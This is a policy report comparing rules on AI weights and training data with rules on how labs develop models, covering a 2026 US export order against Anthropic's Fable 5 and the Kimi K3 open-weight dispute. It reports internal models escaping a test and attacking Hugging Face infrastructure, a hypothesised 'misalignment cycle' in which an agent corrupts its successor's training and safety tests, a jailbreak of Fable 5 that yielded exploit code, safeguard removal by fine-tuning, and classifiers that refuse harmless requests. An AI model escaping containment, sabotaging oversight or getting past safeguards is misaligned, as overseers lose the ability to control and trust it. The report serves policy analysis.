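# Regulating model weights and training data, or regulating how AI labs develop their models

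## What a regulator could control, and the failures it might prevent

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, government orders and voluntary commitments meant to prevent serious harm from the most capable AI models. A few companies train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI in China. At the start of 2026, most of their risk management was still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

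A regulator could control a model's weights, its training data and access to either, or it could control what a developer does while building the model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds them can run and alter the model. Rules on development would cover how the company trains, tests, guards and monitors a model, and what work it gives the model before anyone outside the company has seen it. The choice of target affects which accidents and crimes a law can stop. For example, a ban on exporting weights would not help if an experiment went wrong in the company's own data centre. Once strangers have downloaded a copy of the model, it is too late for a duty to monitor experiments to help.

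### From data to release

A developer first collects a huge number of examples from the internet, deletes duplicates and filters out some harmful material. Pre-training then uses these examples to produce a model, which is a network of connected processing units. When the model's output is wrong, an algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. A frontier pre-training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Only frontier runs need that much hardware, so legislators can single them out with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

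The result is a base model, which has broad abilities but has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The developer then adapts it through fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training. People or automatic checks score the model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones that score well. The developer also surrounds the model with software that gives it tools and screens its inputs and outputs. Safeguards are therefore in both the weights and the surrounding software. Someone who downloads the model gets its trained tendency to refuse, which is part of the weights, but not the input filter, which runs on the developer's servers.

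The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools with little supervision, now do much of this internal work. Companies can use a model internally before it has safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that they often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research, and may let internal systems write experimental code or launch training runs. The last stage is release to outsiders, which some models never reach.

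| Stage | What a rule can control | Thing or conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Which material may enter the training set | Thing |
| Training run | The size of the run; tests while it is under way | Both |
| Finished weights | Where the files may go; how well the developer guards them | Both |
| Safeguards | What the model and the service around it must refuse; how hard the refusals are to remove | Conduct |
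| Internal deployment | What AI agents may do, who watches them, which incidents the developer must report | Conduct |
| Release | Who gets access, of what kind and after what tests | Both |

Some laws apply to a whole company because of its size or activity, an approach called entity-based regulation.

### Why weights matter

Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a set of files that can be copied for almost nothing. Anyone who has the files can run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune it until it no longer refuses anything.

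Stripping the safeguards from the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. But someone only has to do it once, because a professional team can post the altered version for less skilled people to download and run.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse a public release. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find the file elsewhere.

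METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* extends the point to weights that a company never releases. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, observes that a company can end the risks of a public service by switching it off, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use. But stopping a training run does not end the risk that someone steals the weights, because they remain on a server.

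### Between fully closed and fully open

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts the ways developers can release a model into seven levels, from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders cannot use a fully closed model, such as Google's Flamingo. Midjourney v7 is available only through its maker's own application. Other companies' software can also send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4 through an API (application programming interface), and OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The BigScience project's BLOOM also comes with its training data and code, under some limits on use. A fully open model has no such limits. Most downloadable models come without data or training code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate term for them than the commonly used "open source".

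The important distinction for a regulator is between offering fine-tuning as a service and letting users download a model's weights. A developer that offers only the service keeps some operational control, such as the power to monitor users and cut them off. Once users can download the weights, none of these interventions are available, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

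Access also differs between groups. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) call the whole arrangement an "access regime". For example, a government safety institute might get the weights, trusted researchers a fine-tuning service, and the public a chat window. A regime can also change over time. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

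Openness has substantial benefits. Outside researchers can examine a model's internal workings, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people can adapt a model to languages that large developers neglect. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn that access that is too loose can permanently spread an unsafe model around the world, while access that is too tight can hold back safety research and leave decisions about AI to very few people.

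### Marginal risk

How dangerous a release is depends partly on what people can already get. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools make possible. Much of the dispute over open weights, including an open letter in their favour in mid-2026, is about how large this risk is. Estimating it requires a baseline, and there is no agreed one. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) mentions search engine results as one candidate and leaves the choice to further research. The choice can change the estimate considerably, because a model may add little risk compared with competing models but a great deal compared with a search engine.

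OpenAI applied the idea to its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared the models with closed models and with open-weight models already available, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. On a test of the practical know-how and troubleshooting that biological work requires, the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model, and the open-weight rivals did about as well. This close match made the marginal risk small but not zero, and OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

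Small increases in risk also accumulate. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds at most one unit of risk. Ten releases in a row can each pass and together add ten units. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, as well as each model.

### Six failure scenarios

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a model by outsiders to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one case, in which someone sought help with a grant application for research on the transmissibility and immune evasion of the chikungunya virus. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, which they could do because it passed through the company's servers. If the same person had sent the request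 to a downloaded model, no company would have seen it.

*Theft* puts a closed model's weights in the hands of people who face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain its developer. The *International AI Safety Report* lists no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but notes that leading AI companies have suffered other breaches, such as an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

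*Loss of control inside the developer* means that an AI system, during training, testing or internal use, acts against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot readily stop. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models got out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. One of them was a pre-release model, so a rule about release would not yet have applied to it.

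Five months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The two conflict less than they seem to, because that judgement concerned systems outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate category, "bounded" loss of control, for events that could do great damage but that people can still contain. It dates the first real-world series of bounded incidents to 2026 and traces all of them to internal deployment.

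*Loss of control after release* is the same failure, but it occurs when customers or downloaders are using the model. A company might use an open-weight model to build an agent that runs its computer network, unaware that the model can get around monitoring software. The developer may find the flaw and publish a fix, but it cannot make the company install it, whereas the host of a closed model can update every user at once. There is little evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. Tse and colleagues see none they consider substantial, so they leave it off their list of dangers that open release worsens. Z.AI, which releases open-weight models, co-wrote that framework, but the framework includes a commitment to add the risk if such evidence appears.

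*Secret development by a rival state* would take place out of sight of other countries' regulators. A programme that stayed secret would leave no public example, and the nearest documented case involves named companies rather than a hidden state programme. In September 2026, US security agencies said that six China-based firms had copied abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The case shows that a rival can gain abilities without holding the weights.

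*Concentration of power* leaves a few firms or governments with capabilities that nobody else can check. Stix and colleagues forecast a company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research, pulls far ahead of everyone unnoticed, and ends up with enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. Kwon and Casper give a smaller example of what one company can do with an internal system. They quote Elon Musk's plan for the Grok model to read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, and match users with content. Guarding against the other failures can make this one worse, because locking weights away makes misuse and theft harder but also leaves fewer people able to use and study them.

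### The case for controlling weights and data

An official can check where model weights are stored, who holds copies and whether the public can download them. These are questions of fact, and answering them requires no view on how a company ought to do research. Conduct inside a company is much harder to check. Kwon and Casper found that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. Internal systems also change continuously, so an assessor has no fixed versions to approve one by one.

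The case for regulating weights is stronger because a company can correct a bad development practice later, but nobody can take back published weights. Weights published in one country also create risks in every other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the management of open-weight misuse a shared international interest for this reason. Regulators can intervene even earlier by controlling training data, because users cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned, although they can still supply the missing information from outside.

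Critics answer that guarding one company's weights achieves little if similar ones soon appear elsewhere. Open-weight models have consistently trailed the closed frontier by only six to twelve months, according to research cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Tse and colleagues argue that whether open release raises or lowers overall risk depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open-weight capabilities improve and attackers get hold of them. On that view, weight controls that only delay attackers by some months are still useful if defenders use the time to adapt.

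### The case for controlling what developers do

Dangerous abilities and tendencies first appear in the developer's own data centre, before anyone else gets the weights. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of release because companies use their best systems to build the next ones. Tests done only before a public launch miss whatever happened earlier, such as sabotage by a model or misuse by an employee.

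The scale of internal use makes the argument urgent. Pistillo and colleagues report that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and that the share of the company's AI research that its models led had risen from under 1% in February to 26%. Automatic monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

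Pistillo and colleagues fear a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with goals its developer did not intend helps train its successor and corrupts the training data or the scoring so that the successor acquires the same goals. The agent also skews the safety tests, and the staff notice nothing. The successor is more capable, and the process repeats. No one has observed a full cycle, but the companies' own figures document the delegation that would make one possible. A rule about weights would not restrict that delegation as long as the files stayed where they belonged.

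A drawback of this approach, which its supporters acknowledge, is that it is hard to see inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that outsiders often cannot judge internal AI use without direct access to a developer's systems, and proposes giving evaluators that access. Kwon and Casper cite as precedents the government inspectors on site at US nuclear plants and the requirement that drug companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. Such arrangements require a state with authority over the developer, so they offer no protection against a secret programme abroad.

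The two approaches overlap in practice. METR wants developers to secure their weights, as well as test models earlier and monitor internal use. Filtering training data is also work that a developer's staff must do. A law requiring a company to protect its weights from theft would regulate the company's conduct in order to protect the weights, and an inspector would have to check its passwords, staff vetting and network logs as well as the files.

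## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's closed models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer. Export law normally governs goods, software and technical information that leave a country. The Department had tried once before to apply export law to AI models, through a rule on model weights that it published in January 2025 and abandoned four months later.

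### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if the model was trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. The Bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used computation to estimate capability because models trained with more of it generally perform better. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because the weights of models below that were already stored all over the world, so a licence requirement could no longer contain them.

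The Bureau would refuse licences for most countries by default. A single diversion could permanently give a terrorist group all the model's capabilities. Companies headquartered in any of eighteen partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive weights without a licence if they met set security standards. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced on chips made with US technology.

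Open-weight models needed no licence. US export law largely does not cover published information, a point that became important again in the dispute over the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Bureau also judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for the time being. No known open-weight model had passed the threshold, and the best ones were weaker than the best closed models. Small research groups used open-weight models to study safety, and small businesses built products on them, such as translation software.

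This exemption also limited the control on closed models. If a closed model was less capable than the best open-weight one, its weights needed no licence either, because a hostile government would have no reason to steal them. If somebody published an open-weight model as good as a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer operations would become exempt, including those above the original threshold.

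The rule allowed two activities that the 2026 order would restrict. Foreign customers could keep using the most advanced models through apps and APIs, and foreign employees of companies based in the United States or the eighteen partners could work with the weights without a licence.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the rule two days before the deadline. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have burdened US companies and stifled innovation, and would have offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Neither reason contradicts the view that stolen weights would be dangerous. The Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. When Anthropic launched its new models thirteen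 months later, no export restriction applied to them.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme, for finding and repairing software weaknesses. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic had held back an earlier model of similar ability, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was too good at finding such weaknesses.

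The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the two models to any destination, or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

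The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and objected to the recall of a product that reached hundreds of millions of people.

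Two weeks later, in a second letter dated 26 June, the Department let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that the letter also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. In the letter, the Department credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the order until 30 June, when the Department lifted the controls on both models. Customers worldwide could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

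### The reported way round the safeguards

The first letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government feared that foreign users could gain access to the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for the Glasswing partners.

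Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. It gave the same tasks to other models and reported that several weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's argument is about marginal risk, that cutting off Fable 5 protects nobody if anyone can get the same help from rival models.

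Anthropic also explained why its safeguards had blocked such ordinary work. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic set them to refuse many probably harmless requests, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets a user into that margin, where the model might help with routine defensive work. Thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, which would let a user get help with a whole class of harmful tasks.

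Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That supports the company's account of the safeguards but doesn't establish whether the rival models really matched Fable 5.

The Department published no detailed case for the order, but one can be made. Beneath its safeguards, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic also expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak. An official could reasonably treat the Amazon researchers' small breach as a warning that another team might achieve a larger one. Anthropic replies that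 this reasoning would stop every frontier release, because no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It relies instead on making serious jailbreaks hard to find and on monitoring use so that it can shut them down quickly.

The order restricted who could use the model, and the two sides settled the matter by changing how Anthropic guards and tests it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Under the draft, severity depends on how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many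 kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could learn it. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

### How use of a model became an export

If an engineer in California shows controlled technical information to a colleague who is a foreign citizen, US export rules can treat this as an export to the colleague's country. Lawyers call it a "deemed export". The rules do not count lawful permanent residents (green card holders) as foreign persons.

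The Department usually announces controls in public rules, but it can also privately notify one company that a particular transaction needs a licence, using an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was of the same kind, but it covered every foreigner in the world rather than specific buyers. It was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

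Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal powers that Lutnick's letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

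Either power applied only if the model was something that export law covers and letting a person use it was an export. Lawyers dispute both points. The law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The Diffusion Rule had controlled weights, which are files, but the new letter seemed to control the model itself.

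The second question affects far more companies. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a request, the weights stay on the server and only text comes back. The Bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the Bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the Bureau already had that power. Mayer Brown reads the letter more narrowly, as addressing the offensive cyber help these models could produce rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. If that is right, fewer cloud services would be at risk of similar orders, but the letter would still require a licence for access.

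If a US company had connected Fable 5 to its sales software, a foreign employee could also cause a deemed export by using that software, without opening Claude. Greenberg Traurig advised companies that built on the models to trace every system that might pass requests to them.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Weights of closed models above a compute threshold | Two named models |
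| Foreign use of a hosted model | No new restriction | Licence required |
| Developer's own foreign staff | Exempt at US and partner-country companies | Licence required at first |
| Partner countries | Eighteen on easier terms | No exceptions at first |
| Form | Public rule with a compliance date | Private letter with immediate effect |

The order's breadth was hard to reconcile with the military-intelligence regulation. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the regulation concerns certain users in specified countries, yet the letter restricted a Canadian programmer as much as a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the Department a factual basis for concern about foreign military-intelligence services, but found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that concern.

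Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. In its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked whether the Department had carried out the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

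The Department's legal theory remains untested in court. Legion LegalTech, a US company that has developers in Canada and lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that no existing export category covers access to a model in the cloud. It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

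### Voluntary review, with an export power behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a much less restrictive system, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for new models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but does not remove their existing powers under export law.

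Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI voluntarily showed the government its next model, GPT-5.6, and at the government's request released it first to vetted partners only. OpenAI described this restriction, which DW also reported, as a short-term step towards wider release. After 12 June, however, any company that received such a request knew that the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models off the market in an evening.

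In August the administration finished the review framework that the executive order called for, but did not publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework tests the cyber abilities of "state-of-the-art" closed models before release and leaves out open-weight models. One likely reason is that reviewing a model's safeguards is of little use when anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Another is that officials wanted US companies to publish more open models to compete with China's.

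The result is a system whose criteria outsiders cannot read. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants binding federal rules, so it has reason to stress the faults of the present arrangement. The two June cases support the claim about unspecified criteria better than the claim about preventing releases. Anthropic had already released its models when the letter came, and OpenAI delayed a wide release but did not cancel it. One of the bills before Congress in late 2026 would create a formal licence to release a model, which would at least put the criteria in law.

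### What the order could prevent

The letter restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will attack a computer network. It would have allowed an American criminal to keep using the model and cut off a security team at a foreign bank. Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. This prevented the misuse that concerned the government while the model was off, but defenders everywhere also lost access, and Axios reported that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered. If Anthropic's comparison was right, attackers lost little, because they could do the same work with other models.

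The order would not have stopped someone from stealing the weights, because a thief would not apply for a licence and the letter set no standard for protecting the weights, which remained on Anthropic's servers throughout. The Diffusion Rule came closer to addressing theft, since it made security measures a condition of storing advanced weights abroad.

The order did not restrict how Anthropic trained or tested its models, or how its American staff used them at work. It could even have hindered safety work inside the company, because any foreign employees who studied or monitored the two models would have needed a licence to continue. A rule about foreign customers also would not have affected the internal test that OpenAI's models escaped in July. ARI's proposal would extend federal oversight to internal use.

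A shutdown like this one could help if people lost control of a model after its release, although the Department did not order it for that purpose. Anthropic removed a model from general use within hours. The same step would stop every customer agent that depended on the hosted model, provided somebody noticed the problem.

The order could stop a rival state's intelligence services from using two strong models for hacking, but it could not reveal or slow a secret programme to train that state's own models. The Diffusion Rule would have done somewhat more, because it also restricted exports of the chips such a programme needs.

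Orders like this one can both reduce and increase concentration of power. A government that can halt a company's most powerful product is a check on that company, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. But in June, one department acted against one company by private letter, then chose which organisations would get Mythos 5 back first. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. That suspicion was hard to dispel because the government did not explain its reasons. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days without a ruling from any judge. ARI's proposal would let officials issue an emergency order at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

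## Kimi K3 and the dispute over open weights

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after customers regained access to Fable 5, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights before the end of the month. The model came close to the best American ones. Anthropic had been able to withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because the weights were on its own servers, but nobody would be able to withdraw Kimi K3 once its weights were public. US officials discussed restrictions on Chinese models, more than 200 companies signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that his company had ever wanted a ban.

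### A near-frontier model that anyone can download

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Moonshot AI's release announcement, *Kimi-K3* (2026), describes it as the first open model of about that size. For the first eleven days, people could use it only through hosted services. On 27 July, Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and fine-tune them (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is about a hundred times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes, so most users will rent the model from a hosting company, but an organisation with powerful enough servers can run it privately.

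In early rankings, Kimi K3 came third on one independent index of general ability, second on another and first on a leaderboard for building web pages, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Moonshot itself said that the model still trailed the strongest closed models.

Government testers found a larger gap in hacking. The US testing centre CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. One of the two main tests in CAISI (2026), ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest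 models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network has no active defenders and contains a deliberate way in, so CAISI concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody has given it initial access.

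The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, which the public cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal would therefore be choosing between an unrestricted Kimi K3 and a stronger US model that often refuses, so the marginal risk of Kimi K3 could be larger than the test scores suggest.

### Washington's plans

Some US officials had tried to restrict Chinese models in 2025 and were trying again, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). They had considered four measures:

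- adding Chinese AI companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US companies may not supply with controlled goods, software or technology without a licence
- an official warning about threats from Chinese AI labs
- an executive order letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- rules under the government's powers to protect supply chains

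Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all four, but several of them had since left. In the week after Kimi K3's launch, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through covert distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Officials also defended open models in general, a distinction that Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) said could let them act against Chinese companies without restricting all open weights. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noted that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as a category.

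The administration did not impose the restrictions. It changed course after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. The August review framework states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

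In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would make US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Such a rule would discourage ordinary businesses by embarrassing them, but it would not affect anyone who uses a model in secret.

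### The letter and Amodei's reply

The industry letter, dated 24 July, began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. By 2 August it had 235, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, joined after first staying out.

In the letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and others can make modified versions that are hard to trace. They argue that banning open weights is the wrong response, and ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, avoid premature restrictions, and base protections on demonstrated harms.

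Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei answered in a post for Anthropic on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights.

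Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks it does not matter whether these models are open, since the most dangerous one might be given only to the army and secret police. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious alignment problems, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may make these dangers worse, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

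He proposed three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China, including through smuggling. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation. Finally, every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, but weaker models from universities and start-ups should be exempt.

Amodei and the letter's signatories both oppose a ban and want targeted laws against unlawful copying. They disagree about whether a developer should have to show that a powerful open model is safe before releasing it or whether the government should wait for evidence of harm. An article in Tech Policy Press took Amodei's side on this point, arguing that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that they should not be exempt from the duties placed on closed ones. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban,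 Chinese AI Models* proposed making access to the US market depend on passing the tests.

Both sides had money at stake. A ban would have removed cheap competitors to Anthropic, as Amodei acknowledged. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer cannot recall published weights, but defenders of open weights argue that this permanence is also a benefit. A hospital that builds a tool on a downloaded model knows that no company or government can take the model away, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access overnight. That is a good reason to keep harmless models open, but permanence is a problem when a model's dangers appear late, because attackers keep their copies too.

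The developer also gives up monitoring. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that nobody can apply filters or bans to every copy of a public model. Hosting companies could still watch the customers who rent Kimi K3 from them, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to recognise that the firms providing access are often best placed to act. Such monitoring would catch careless criminals, but a careful one could run the model privately or use a host in a country with little oversight.

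Cost might once have deterred such people. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro was weaker on that test, but a criminal can afford many more attempts with it.

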